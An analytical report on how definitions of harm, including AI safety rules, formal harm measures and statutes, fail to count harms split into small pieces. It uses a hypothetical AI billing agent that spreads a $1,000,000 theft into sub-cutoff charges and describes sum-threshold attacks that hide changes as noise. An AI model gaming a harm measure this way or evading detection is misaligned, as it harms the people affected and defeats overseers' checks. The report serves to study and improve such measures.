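# How definitions of harm miss harm that is split into small pieces or spread over many people

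## What it means to split a harm

Splitting a harm means dividing it into pieces so small, so unlikely or so thinly spread that the definition of harm being used counts few or none of them. Laws, accounting rules and the safety rules of AI systems often disregard losses below some size or probability, and they often judge each act, or each person affected, separately. Both practices save work and usually miss little harm. But a very large loss can consist entirely of pieces below the limit, so anyone who plans around the definition can do great damage without breaching it. The problem has arisen in computer fraud and politics, in philosophical debates about whether trivial harms add up, and in AI researchers' attempts to write down what a machine must not do.

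Suppose an automated billing agent is looking for a way to collect $1,000,000 that isn't its own. Its safety rule forbids harming customers but doesn't count any loss under $10 per person per charge. If the agent charges 40 people $25,000 each, the rule counts a harm of $1,000,000. The agent could instead charge a million people $1 each, and the rule would count no harm even though the customers lose the same total.

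The million small losses may well be less bad than the 40 large ones, since a person who loses $25,000 may lose a home and hardly anyone misses a dollar. But this rule counts the small losses as no harm at all, when their total harm is far from zero.

### The parts of a definition of harm

Philosophers have not agreed on what harm is. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) quotes the philosopher Ben Bradley, who called the notion "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it with better-behaved ones. This report does not need to settle the dispute, because anyone applying a definition of harm has to specify the same five things whichever side is right: an outcome, a baseline, a cutoff (which may be zero), a unit of assessment and a way of aggregating. Together these make up a harm measure, a rule that assigns a number, or a yes or no, to the harm an act does.

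The outcome is the part of how things turn out that the definition takes into account. For the billing agent, it is the money in a customer's account. Theorists usually assign each outcome a utility, a number that is higher the better off a person is. Dollars can stand in for utility in the billing case, though this treats a dollar as worth the same to everyone.

Harm also depends on a baseline, the state of affairs with which the actual outcome is compared. The usual baseline is counterfactual, meaning what would have happened otherwise. According to the account that Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) describe in *Counterfactual harm* as the most widely accepted, an act harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. A customer who pays a bogus $1 charge would otherwise have had $1 more, so the charge harms her by $1. But "otherwise" can mean several things. Richens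 and colleagues suggest that the natural comparison is a placebo for a drug and standard clinical practice for a negligent doctor. Beckers and colleagues use a default utility, a level of well-being below which a person counts as harmed, and they accept that people will argue about where it lies. Two people who disagree over whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending the patient's life may simply hold different defaults.

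The cutoff is the size or probability below which a definition counts a harm as zero. In the billing rule, the cutoff is $10. Cutoffs are usually sensible in origin, because investigating a 40-cent discrepancy costs more than 40 cents and small differences are often noise.

The unit of assessment is whatever a measure evaluates one at a time, such as an act, a time step, a person, an incident or a whole plan. In the billing rule, the unit is one charge to one person. Where the unit ends can determine whether the measure counts a harm. Beckers and colleagues deliberately include all the effects of an act that bear on a person's well-being in a single outcome, and whoever builds such a model has to decide how much to include. If the outcome includes only one $1 charge, the customer's loss is below the $10 cutoff, but if it includes a year of daily $1 charges, she has lost $365 and the cutoff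 no longer excludes the harm.

Aggregation means combining harms across times, possible outcomes or people into one verdict. The standard tool for uncertain outcomes is expected value, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. A 1 in 25,000 chance of losing $25,000 is an expected loss of $1. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) treats aggregation over uncertainty and aggregation over people as separate problems, and warns that the obvious procedure of summing everyone's expected harm can give answers that most people would reject. Aggregation over time is a third problem.

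Whether a rule counts a split harm also depends on whether it adds up the losses before applying its cutoff. The billing rule discards small losses before adding, so it counts a million losses of $1 as zero. If it applied the cutoff to the total instead, it would count $1,000,000. The rule misses the theft because it applies a cutoff to each charge. A $10 cutoff on the whole plan would catch it, and so would a charge-by-charge rule with no cutoff.

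Statutes contain the same parts. *California SB 53* (2025) regulates developers of the most advanced AI models, and California was still implementing it in November 2026, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026). The law defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise "from a single incident" of certain listed kinds, such as expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical weapon. The outcomes are death, injury and lost property, the cutoff is 50 people or $1 billion, and the unit is the incident. Casualties are added up within an incident but, in this definition, not across incidents. The baseline is implicit in the words about material contribution.

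Under this definition, a foreseeable risk of one incident that kills 51 people can qualify, but a foreseeable risk of ten incidents that kill 50 people each cannot, even though 500 people would die. A high cutoff is unsurprising in a definition of catastrophe, and people are unlikely to split disasters deliberately to stay below it. It is harder to decide how many incidents to count when a slow failure hurts a few people a week for a year.

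### Time, probability and persons

The billing agent can get under its $10 cutoff by dividing the money over time, over probability or over people.

- **Time.** The agent bills each of the 40 people no more than $9.99 at a time. It needs 2,503 charges apiece, just under seven a day for a year, to collect $25,000 from each of them.
- **Probability.** The agent exposes each of a million customers to a 1 in 25,000 chance of a $25,000 charge. If the rule goes by expected loss before the charge, it finds $1 a head.
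- **Persons.** The agent takes $1, once, from each of a million people.

The excuse that small losses hardly hurt applies only to the plan that spreads the money over a million people. When the agent splits the harm over time, the same 40 people end the year $25,000 poorer, as in the undisguised theft. When it splits the harm over probability, about 40 people still lose $25,000 each, and the only change is that nobody knows their names in advance. This last plan works only if the rule is applied before the draw, because a check on the charges afterward would find every large one.

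A harm can also be split in both directions at once. Ten charges of $1 to each of 100,000 people also bring in $1 million, and each charge is far below $10.

### Cases that resemble splitting

Damage with a tipping point can look much like harm defined by a cutoff. A lake may take in fertilizer for years with little visible change and then lose its fish in one season. But the lake's tipping point is a physical fact about the lake, while a cutoff is only part of a definition. Changing the billing rule's cutoff from $10 to $20 or to 50 cents doesn't change how much an agent took when it charged someone $1. This difference matters when a person defends a small contribution by saying "My part made no difference." That might be true of some fertilizer that leaves the lake short of its tipping point, but it is false of a $1 charge, because somebody loses $1. Both features can occur in one case,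 as when a $1 charge overdraws an account and triggers a bank fee many times its size.

Compensating for a harm with a later benefit raises a different issue. Suppose the agent takes $25,000 from a customer in March and pays her $30,000 in June. On the counterfactual account, the agent did not harm her overall because she ends up better off, even if she suffered in the meantime. It is debatable whether benefits should cancel harms this freely. Richens and colleagues measure harm and benefit separately when an act might lead to either, so a treatment's chance of curing a patient does not simply cancel its chance of killing one. But that concerns how to weigh harm against benefit. In the billing theft, the customers get nothing back, and the measured harm is still zero.

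Harm can also be missed because nobody has measured it. People spend hours on the telephone over billing errors, and a company may have no figures for that time. The million $1 charges, by contrast, are recorded to the cent, and an analyst with the ledger could easily total them. Better measurement would help with the lost hours, but not with the charges if a rule discards small amounts. The distinction is less clear when the cutoff depends on what someone notices. A customer who skims a bank statement for large items also applies a cutoff, and for her an ignored loss is no different from an unmeasured one.

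### Salami slicing and sum-threshold attacks

An older name for this is salami slicing, after the way a salami is cut into thin slices. The U.S. Department of Justice's booklet *Computer Crime* (1979) listed "salami techniques" among the new jargon of computer fraud and defined them as taking small amounts from a large number of accounts. A dishonest bank programmer might move 10 or 15 cents from each of a few hundred accounts into a favored one. The money stays on the bank's books, so the totals still balance, and no customer loses enough to complain. People usually trace the political use of the phrase to Mátyás Rákosi, the Hungarian communist leader, who boasted of having cut away his party's rivals slice by slice after the Second World War.

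A newer name from discussions among AI safety researchers, sum-threshold attack, describes the mechanism more exactly. The effect depends on the sum of many small pushes, while detection or blame depends on whether any single push crosses a threshold. For example, a messenger carrying a list of 100 numbers, each with a little random noise, might want to raise their total by 100. Adding 100 to one number would give the messenger away, but adding 1 to every number raises the total just as much, and each change can pass for noise if the noise is about that large.

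"Salami" suggests a whole that someone cuts up, such as a bank's deposits. A sum-threshold attack needs no such whole. Thousands of computers can knock out a website by sending it requests that each look like an ordinary visitor's. (That attack also involves a tipping point, since the site copes until its capacity runs out.)

### Why an optimizer matters

Cutoffs work well when harms are accidental. Suppose a company makes 10,000 honest billing mistakes in a year. 9,000 are under $10 and average $3, and the other 1,000 are larger and average $200. A $10 cutoff lets the company skip 90 percent of the reviews while missing about 12 percent of the loss ($27,000 of $227,000). Many managers would reasonably accept that tradeoff.

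An optimizer is a person, firm or AI system that searches for the plan scoring best under given rules. Let the billing agent's score be the money it collects minus some multiple λ of the harm its rule registers. Taking $25,000 from each of 40 people then scores

1,000,000 − λ × 1,000,000,

and taking $1 from each of a million people scores

1,000,000 − λ × 0.

The small charges score best for every λ above zero. If a designer finds the agent stealing and raises the penalty, large thefts become less attractive, but small ones stay exactly as profitable as before. Richens and colleagues propose a similar objective, utility minus a multiple of harm, but their measure has no $10 cutoff and counts any shortfall, however slight. The billing agent's fault lies in the rule that determines which losses the penalty counts. The agent can choose the small charges just by comparing scores, without intending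 to deceive or recognizing the cutoff as a loophole.

People who dealt with fraud noticed early that safeguards against accidental loss generally fail against intentional loss, while safeguards against intentional acts generally work against accidents too. The U.S. Department of Justice booklet presents this as professional judgment, without figures, and acknowledges that organizations lose far more to errors and omissions than to crime. Sabien (2024), in *Thresholding*, applies similar reasoning to social groups. Sabien argues that someone who wanted to do a group as much damage as possible would avoid a single disaster and instead commit a string of objectionable acts, each defensible or too minor to be worth a complaint. This thought experiment attributes the choice of plan to a person who knows what the group will let pass, but it cannot tell us how often anyone behaves this way.

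The work needed to split a theft into small pieces used to give some protection against it. A clerk who wanted to steal a million dollars one dollar at a time would have had to falsify a million entries, and could have been caught at each one. Software has removed most of that work, though the risk of complaints remains. The 1979 booklet already mentions crimes that took less than three milliseconds.

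A rule's past record is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work. A company that tested the $10 cutoff on last year's honest mistakes would find that the rule missed 12 percent of the loss, and might reasonably keep it. But that test doesn't show how the rule would perform against an agent that chooses its charges with the cutoff in mind, because such an agent can make the rule miss all of the loss.

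## What two formal definitions count as harm

The billing agent's $10 cutoff is in plain view, so a careful designer would question it, but a cutoff in a definition can be harder to see. In 2022 two groups of researchers published formal definitions of harm, intended partly for AI systems, and each group has since criticized the other's. Richens and colleagues count any shortfall from what a default action would have brought as harm. Beckers and colleagues, who revised an extended version of *Quantifying Harm* in 2026, count a shortfall only if it leaves the person below a default level of well-being, which acts as a cutoff.

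Both groups use causal models, which are sets of equations describing how some things depend on others. To find out how a patient would have done without a drug, they change the treatment in the equations, keep the patient's constitution the same and recalculate the result.

### Harm as a shortfall from a default action

Suppose an agent takes action a in circumstances x, and outcome y follows. Richens and colleagues compare this with a default action, written ā, such as giving a placebo or leaving an account alone. The harm is

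h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y\*) × max{0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y)}

Here y\* is an outcome that the default action might have brought, and P(y\*) is the probability that it would have, given everything that actually happened. U is the utility of the person affected, and Σ sums over every possible y\*. The "max" turns negative differences into zero, so cases where the default would have been worse don't change the total harm. For a bogus $1 charge, the sum has a single term, because the customer would certainly have kept the dollar.

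Before acting, an agent doesn't know which outcome will follow. It can still calculate the expected harm, by averaging over the outcomes that its action might have:

E[h] = Σ P(y) × h(a, x, y)

where P(y) is the probability that action a leads to y. Richens and colleagues define expected benefit, E[b], in the same way with the subtraction reversed. They then prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the expected utility of the action minus that of the default. An agent that simply maximizes expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm that comes with an equal amount of extra benefit. To make an agent more reluctant, they have it choose the action with the highest value of

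E[U] − λE[h]

The number λ is the agent's harm aversion. The agent requires 1 + λ units of extra benefit for each unit of extra harm. At λ = 1 it requires two units, and at λ = 0 it goes by expected utility alone.

In one of their examples, an AI assistant manages an investment for a user named Alice. By default, the assistant leaves the investment alone, and it returns $100 on average with a standard deviation of $100, so Alice might lose money. The assistant can instead multiply her stake by up to 20 or make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10. Multiplying by 20 raises the expected return to $2,000, but it also turns a $100 loss into a $2,000 loss, and the expected harm is about $158. The safe trade has an expected return of $110 and no harm, since Alice always ends up $10 ahead of the default. An assistant that follows the rule multiplies the stake if λ is below about 12 and makes the safe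 trade if λ is higher.

### Harm as a fall below a default utility

Beckers and colleagues start from an act x that led to outcome o. They consider alternative acts x′ and the outcomes o′ that these would have brought, and they add a default utility, d. In their definition, act x harms a person if it meets two conditions:

- **H1.** The person's utility is below the default: u(o) < d.
- **H2.** There is some alternative act x′ such that doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than a better outcome o′, so that u(o) < u(o′).

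The amount of harm, measured against a given alternative, is

max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

The term min(d, u(o′)) is the lower of the default and the utility of the alternative outcome. If several alternatives satisfy H2, the harm is the largest value any of them gives. If none does, the harm is zero.

They illustrate this with a tip. Alice has a $100 meal in a restaurant where a 20 percent tip is customary. The waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100, and the default is 0.2. If Alice has only $5 and leaves all of it, she does the waiter no harm, because she had no better alternative. If she leaves $1 of the $5, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If she has $30, any tip of $20 or more counts as no harm, although the waiter would have preferred all $30.

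Beckers and colleagues want a default because without one, every shortfall from the best available act would be a harm, and Alice would harm the waiter whenever she kept a dollar she could have given. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, they imagine Batman thinking of giving Robin a set of golf clubs and then keeping them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but most people would say that Batman failed to benefit him, not that he harmed him. If the default utility is set at having no clubs, H1 fails, so under the definition Batman does no harm. The default can also differ between places. A diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

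H2 is also necessary because the default may be unattainable. If the best available surgery brings only temporary relief, the patient is still worse off than the default of being healthy, but it would be odd to blame the surgeon for the difference.

In the extended *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues replace the single default with an interval from d_h to d_b. Utility below d_h is a harm, utility above d_b is a benefit, and anything between is neither. If guests at a child's birthday party normally bring gifts costing $15 to $20, a guest who brings a $10 gift harms the child, one who brings a $30 gift benefits her, and one who brings a gift in the normal range does neither. The formula for harm stays the same, with d_h as the default.

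### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Both groups apply their definitions to an example that Richens and colleagues devised. A disease kills half of the people who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the other 40 percent, half of whom then die of the disease. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. Although 80 percent of patients survive under either treatment, both groups accept that doctors prefer Treatment 1. They say this is because it does less harm, but they disagree about how much less.

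| Of every 100 patients treated | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Die | 20 | 20 |
| Die, but would have lived without treatment | 0 | 10 |
| Die, but would have lived on the other treatment | 16 | 16 |
| Die, with the choice of treatment as the cause (Beckers and colleagues) | 16 | 20 |

The figures assume that surviving the disease untreated, responding to Treatment 1 and tolerating Treatment 2 are independent of one another.

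Richens and colleagues take no treatment as the default action, so their answer is in the second row. Treatment 1 either helps or does nothing, so it harms 0 percent of patients. Treatment 2 kills 20 patients in 100, and half of those would have survived the disease without treatment, so it harms 10 percent.

Beckers and colleagues compare each treatment with every alternative and set the default utility at being cured. Of the 20 patients who die on Treatment 1, 16 (80 percent) would have lived on Treatment 2, so choosing Treatment 1 harmed them. The other four would have died whatever the doctor did. Treatment 1 did not interfere with their disease, so it did not cause their deaths. Treatment 2 directly kills all 20 patients who die on it, so its harm is 20 percent.

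Four of those 20 would have died whatever the doctor did. They count as harmed because Beckers and colleagues use a broader idea of cause than "it would not have happened otherwise." Their test can hold some facts fixed while changing the act. In this case the disease didn't kill the patient, because the drug did so first. If we hold that fact fixed and take away the drug, the patient lives. This seems right for poisoning, since poisoning someone with a fatal illness is still killing them. But this broader idea of cause is the only source of the difference between 16 and 20 percent. If the test were whether another choice would have saved the patient, both treatments would harm 16 percent, and the definition could not explain the doctors' preference.

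Richens and colleagues think this idea of cause counts some things as harm that are not. In their example, an officer does not try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter then kills the soldier. If the officer had tried, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. The broader test can still count the officer's inaction as a harm by holding fixed the fact that the second sharpshooter did not fire.

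A clinical trial cannot confirm their own figure of 10 percent, which is a different weakness. A trial would show that half of untreated patients survive and that 80 percent survive on Treatment 2. Those rates are consistent with zero harm, if the drug kills only people whom the disease would have killed anyway, and with 20 percent harm, if it kills only people who would have recovered without it. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, apply the default-action definition to an AI system's own expectations and reach a similar result. Someone who only watches the system's behavior can put limits on how much harm it expects its decisions to do, but cannot work out the exact amount.

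### Where each definition has a cutoff

The default-action definition counts losses of any size. The "max" in its formula removes gains but no losses, so the billing agent's million $1 charges add up to a harm of $1,000,000. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which presents a method for training AI systems by trial and error, also sets no minimum loss. It counts a person as harmed whenever the chosen action leaves her worse off than a specified alternative would have, and it records both the share of people harmed and the size of their losses.

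The default utility d is a cutoff, like the billing agent's, but it applies to the person's utility after the act instead of the size of the loss. The definition doesn't count a loss of any size if the person is still at or above d afterward. Suppose d is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an act lowers a million people from 0.9 to 0.5. They lose 0.4 each, or 400,000 units of utility in total. H1 isn't met for anyone, because it requires a utility below 0.5. The formula also gives zero harm: min(0.5, 0.9) − 0.5 = 0 for each person, so the total for the million is zero.

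The table compares the two definitions for one person, assuming that the agent could have left her alone and that doing so is the default action.

| Change in the person's utility | Harm with a default action | Harm with a default utility of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.9 to 0.5 | 0.40 | 0 |
| From 0.9 to 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| From 0.45 to 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

This definition does not count one person's loss of 0.4 as harm but does count another's loss of 0.01, because the second person was already below the default. It gives no weight to losses higher up the scale. That has some appeal, since many people think that losses matter more to those who have little, but one could express that view by giving the higher losses less weight instead of none.

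The interval between harm and benefit similarly excludes some losses. An act that moves someone from the top of the interval to the bottom counts as neither a harm nor a benefit, so a wider interval excludes larger losses.

Richens and colleagues show that in the simplest case, with one act, one outcome and no uncertainty, a stricter variant of the rival definition is their own measure with two changes: it uses whichever default action makes the harm largest, and it adds "a cut-off using a default utility." In their example of what can go wrong, someone wins the lottery and a thief takes half the winnings. The victim is still rich, so a definition that counts only bad states as harms might not count the theft. Beckers and colleagues can answer that the default depends on the case and should be high for a lottery winner. That answer works, but the definition then counts the theft as harm only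 if whoever applies it has already chosen a high enough default.

### Choosing the default

The default-action definition also depends on a choice that it doesn't make. Beckers and colleagues point out that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, and a doctor trying to minimize harm would prefer this to Treatment 2, even though half the patients would die instead of a fifth. Richens and colleagues do not propose minimizing harm alone, and their rule weakens the objection without removing it. Counting survival as 1 and death as 0, Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5. No treatment therefore wins whenever λ is above 3. That is not an extreme value by their standards. In a model of doses of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole they try λ = 10 and λ = 100, and they consider a fairly large value appropriate in medicine. (The higher setting lowers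 the best dose only from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day.)

A second objection, from *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, is that under this definition an agent who takes the default action can never do harm. For example, a doctor might follow clinical guidelines and prescribe a drug that causes a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If following the guidelines is the default, the definition compares the prescription with itself, so the harm is zero. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison and does not imply moral approval. They say it can change with the question, so someone asking what the drug did to this patient would compare it with no drug. This reply is reasonable for someone investigating a case afterward, but it is less help to a designer who has to build one default into an AI system in advance, because the definition will assign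 zero harm whenever the system takes that default.

The default also has to stay the same while an agent compares its options. In *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) compare three ways of handling tuberculosis, judging each new treatment against the one before. Strong antibiotics leave at most half of patients worse off than no treatment would, and weak antibiotics leave at most half worse off than strong ones, but weak antibiotics leave between two-thirds and five-sixths worse off than no treatment. Someone who accepted each switch would therefore end up with an option more harmful than the starting point. This result depends on counting the patients who lose and ignoring how much each one loses, and most of those who lose in the final comparison drop only one step on a six-step scale. The rule of Richens and colleagues avoids this problem as long as the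 default is fixed, because it then gives every treatment a single score. In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) defend the general practice of giving harm extra weight. They prove that preferences of this kind are consistent if they rank what happened together with what would have happened under each alternative. Rankings of actual outcomes alone can still be circular when they depend on which options are available.

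A default utility causes a problem because the same level has to apply to everyone whose acts affect a person. Richens and colleagues imagine that Alice decides not to give Bob her golf club, and that Eve then robs him, which she would not have dared to do if he had had the club. Eve clearly harms Bob, so his default must be higher than his utility after the robbery. But then Alice's decision also meets both conditions, and she counts as harming him by keeping her own property. A default action avoids this problem because one can compare Alice's conduct with giving nothing.

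The best defense of the default utility against the case of the million people is to set d at each person's prior state. If d is 0.9 for people who start at 0.9, each of them suffers a harm of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and the total is the full 400,000. The two definitions then agree. Beckers and colleagues set defaults this way themselves in an example about a hospital that could kill a healthy passerby, Billy, and use his organs to save five patients. They take the default to be that all six continue in their current state of health, and conclude that taking the organs harms Billy while leaving him alone harms no one. (They also sketch a version for groups that penalizes concentrating harm on a few people.)

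Even here the prior state is open to interpretation. If the patients' current state means being alive but ill, letting them die leaves them below the default when a better outcome was available, so both H1 and H2 hold. To get the intended answer, "current state" has to include the illness's expected course, which for the five patients is death. But on that reading, a doctor who withheld a cheap cure from a dying patient would not have harmed the patient either.

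Prior states also change, and the verdict can change with them. In another of their examples, a patient can take a drug that keeps her stable at a utility of 0.5 or have surgery that would restore her to 1 but might kill her. Suppose the risk of death is 1 percent. If the default is full health, the drug does a harm of about 0.5 and surgery has an expected harm of at most 0.01, so surgery is far less harmful. If she has taken the drug for so long that 0.5 has become her default, the drug does no harm, surgery has an expected harm of 0.005, and the definition favors the drug. The only difference is that she has become used to being ill. A default that follows what a person is used to can keep falling when harm arrives in stages.

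## Which harm measures reward splitting

Whether an optimizer gains by splitting a harm depends on how the registered harm grows with the size of a piece. A piece is whatever falls within one unit of assessment, such as one charge to one customer. Let f(h) be the harm that a measure registers for a piece of size h. Assume that f(0) = 0, that f is never negative, and that the measure sums f over all the pieces. An optimizer can do a total harm of a + b in one piece, which registers as f(a + b), or in two, which register as f(a) + f(b).

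### The condition for each

Splitting never pays if two pieces always register at least as much as the whole:

f(a) + f(b) ≥ f(a + b) for all a and b

A measure f is split-proof if f(a) + f(b) ≥ f(a + b) for any two pieces of harm a and b, because splitting then never lowers the measured total. Checking two pieces is enough. For three, applying the condition twice gives f(a) + f(b) + f(c) ≥ f(a + b) + f(c) ≥ f(a + b + c), and the same argument covers any number. Mathematicians call such functions subadditive. If the inequality is reversed, the function is called superadditive, and merging pieces never lowers the measured total.

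A measure that resists both splitting and merging has to satisfy both inequalities, which leaves only equality:

f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b)

This is Cauchy's equation, named after the French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy, and it has a short solution.

1. Adding n pieces of size h gives f(nh) = n × f(h).
2. Setting h = 1/n gives f(1/n) = f(1)/n. Adding m such pieces gives f(m/n) = (m/n) × f(1), so f is proportional to size for every fraction.
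3. Since f is never negative, f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b) ≥ f(a), which means that more harm never registers as less. The value of f at a number that isn't a fraction, such as √2, therefore lies between its values at the fractions just below and just above. As those fractions close in, the only value left is √2 × f(1).

So f(h) = c × h, where c is the constant f(1). If c is zero, nobody can game the measure, but it is useless because every harm counts as zero. The third step needs the assumption that f is never negative, because without some such restriction Cauchy's equation also has solutions that are unbounded on every interval, however short.

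A quicker test for many measures is to look at the registered harm per unit, f(h)/h. If this rate never rises as h grows, splitting a harm never lowers the total registered harm, because pieces of size a and b each register at least their proportional share of f(a + b), and those shares add up to f(a + b). Merging never lowers the total if the rate never falls. A measure can fail this second condition and still not reward merging. For example, a measure that registers 1 for every complete 10 units of loss has a rate of 1/10 at a loss of 10 and only 1/19 at a loss of 19, but merging two losses never reduces the number of complete tens.

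### Four shapes

The table shows how much harm five measures count when a total harm of 1,000 is done in one piece, in 100 equal pieces of 10, or in 101 equal pieces of about 9.90. Four of the measures reward splitting, merging or both.

| Measure | 1 piece | 100 pieces | 101 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional: h | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cutoff: h if at least 10, otherwise 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
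| Rising ever faster: h² | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 9,901 |
| Flattening out: √h | 31.6 | 316 | 318 |
| Count of incidents of at least 10 | 1 | 100 | 0 |

With the cutoff, the hundred-and-first piece makes all the difference. Up to 100 equal pieces, splitting gains the agent nothing, and one more piece takes the registered harm from 1,000 to zero. Merging never helps under this measure, since combining two pieces can only bring uncounted losses above the cutoff. (Value at risk, a common measure of financial risk, has a cutoff on probability instead of size.)

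A harm measure can reward splitting even if it has no cutoff. The squared penalty counts every harm above zero, but splitting a harm into n equal pieces divides the total penalty by n. Although a designer might well choose this penalty to punish large harms heavily, an agent that can divide its harm finely enough can bring the total penalty arbitrarily close to zero.

The square root has the opposite weakness, because it rewards combining harms into one piece. An agent that has already done a harm of 900 in one piece has a penalty of 30. Another 100 in the same piece adds only 1.6, whereas the same 100 done separately would add 10. A cap on penalties is an extreme case of this weakness, since any further harm in the same piece adds no penalty once the agent reaches the cap.

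A count of incidents above a cutoff rewards an agent for splitting a harm into pieces that fall below the cutoff, and for merging harms that are each above it. If only losses of 10 or more count, splitting a loss of 12 into two losses of 6 lowers the count from 1 to 0, and merging two losses of 10 into one loss of 20 lowers it from 2 to 1. Whether the agent splits or merges depends on which it is able to do. A billing agent can make its charges as small as it likes, so it can get the count to zero by keeping each one below the cutoff. A factory manager who loses part of a bonus for each serious accident can't make a crushed hand smaller, but may be able to report three injuries from the same afternoon as one accident. A count of catastrophes under California's SB 53 would also reward merging, because an incident that killed 5,000 people would add no more to the count than one that killed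 51.

The two formal definitions of harm differ in whether they reward splitting. The default-action definition of Richens and colleagues counts the whole shortfall in utility, so f(h) = h and neither splitting nor merging losses changes the total. The formula of Beckers and colleagues rewards spreading a loss over more people. In the earlier case of people who start at 0.9 with a default of 0.5, it counts a loss of h as max(0, h − 0.4). Taking 0.8 from one person therefore counts as 0.4, but taking 0.4 from each of two people counts as nothing. Taking the 0.8 from one person in two stages of 0.4 doesn't reduce the total, as long as the default stays at 0.5, because the second stage starts at 0.5 and counts in full.

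### How much spreading really saves

Spreading a loss can also reduce the real harm, and the billing agent's theft of $1,000,000 shows by how much. Suppose every customer has $50,000, and that utility is the natural logarithm of a person's money, a standard assumption under which losing a given percentage is equally bad for rich and poor. Someone who loses $25,000 then loses

ln 50,000 − ln 25,000 = ln 2 ≈ 0.693

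units of utility, and 40 such people lose about 27.7. Someone who loses $1 loses about 0.00002 units, and a million such people lose about 20.0.

| Plan | Real loss of utility | Real saving | Saving under the $10 cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 from each of 40 people, at once | 27.7 | | |
| The same, in charges of at most $9.99 | 27.7 | 0% | 100% |
| A 1 in 25,000 chance of losing $25,000, for each of a million people | 27.7 (expected) | 0% | 100% |
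| $1 from each of a million people | 20.0 | 28% | 100% |

Spreading the theft over a million people reduces the harm by about 28 percent. With the cutoff, the measured harm falls to zero, which leaves out the remaining 72 percent or so.

Spreading the theft over even more people would barely reduce the harm further. Each dollar taken from someone who has $50,000 does at least 1/50,000 of a unit of harm, so the total can't fall below 20 units. The reduction from spreading depends on how much money people have. If each customer has $30,000, spreading cuts the harm by about 53 percent, because a $25,000 loss would leave a person with only $5,000. If each has $250,000, the cut is about 5 percent. Logarithmic utility also leaves out the bank fees and lost time that even a small charge can cause.

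The logarithmic measure fails the test for splitting when h is in dollars, because it assigns more harm per dollar to larger losses. That isn't a fault, since the real harm per dollar also rises this way. A designer should want a measure proportional to the real harm, and dollars are a poor proxy for it when some losses are large enough to change a person's life.

### Creditors, miners and taxpayers

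Economists have studied the same problem since the 1980s in the question of how to divide a bankrupt firm's assets among its creditors. According to *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026), the rule most used in practice is proportional, paying every creditor the same fraction of their claim. Another rule, equal awards, pays everyone the same amount, up to the size of their claim. A third, equal losses, leaves everyone short by the same amount, up to the size of their claim. Equal awards favors a creditor who splits a claim between two names and collects two awards. Equal losses favors two creditors who merge their claims, because they then bear one loss instead of two.

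De Frutos (1999), in *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem*, proved that under a rule for dividing a bankrupt estate, creditors cannot gain by splitting a claim exactly when awards rise at an increasing rate with the claim, and cannot gain by merging claims exactly when awards rise at a decreasing rate. The proof covers rules that are continuous, treat equal claims equally and give any subgroup of creditors the same division when applied again to their combined award. Creditors want a high total award, whereas an optimizer wants low registered harm, so a rule that deters creditors from splitting claims would reward an optimizer for splitting harm if it were used as a harm measure.

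One rule from the Talmud rewards both splitting and merging, much as the incident count does. If the assets cover at most half of the total claims, creditors receive equal amounts, except that nobody gets more than half of their claim. If the assets cover more, creditors lose equal amounts, except that nobody loses more than half of their claim. De Frutos gives an example with four creditors, who claim 100, 200, 300 and 400. When there are 400 to divide, the largest creditor gets 125, but would get 175 in total by posing as two creditors with claims of 200 each. When there are 700 to divide, the two smallest creditors get about 167 between them, but would get 200 by merging.

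In 1982 the game theorist Barry O'Neill proved that the proportional rule is the only one under which creditors cannot gain by merging or splitting their claims. He assumed that the rule pays out all the assets, treats equal claims equally and is continuous, and that adding a creditor with a claim of zero changes nothing. Later proofs dropped most of these assumptions. De Frutos dropped equal treatment and continuity but kept the requirement that no award is negative. *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations* (Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai, 2005) showed that it is enough to rule out gains from merging or splitting between two creditors at a time, provided that there are at least three potential creditors, the rule pays out everything and some award has an upper or lower bound.

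The difficulty in these proofs is that each award could depend on every creditor's claim. But if merging never changes a group's total, all the other creditors can merge into one without affecting what the remaining creditor gets. Her award therefore depends only on her own claim, the sum of the claims and the assets. Letting two creditors merge then gives Cauchy's equation, and the bound on awards rules out its non-linear solutions, as non-negativity does for f.

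*Bi-Compositional Division Rules* (Schlegel, 2026) describes a family of rules that changes smoothly from equal awards to equal losses as a number θ increases. Rules with θ at or below zero resist merging, those with θ at or above zero resist splitting, and only the proportional rule, at θ = 0, does both. The family contains every rule that treats equal claims equally, gives any pair of creditors the same division when they are considered alone, and gives the same result whether the assets are divided at once or the division is revised as their value rises or falls.

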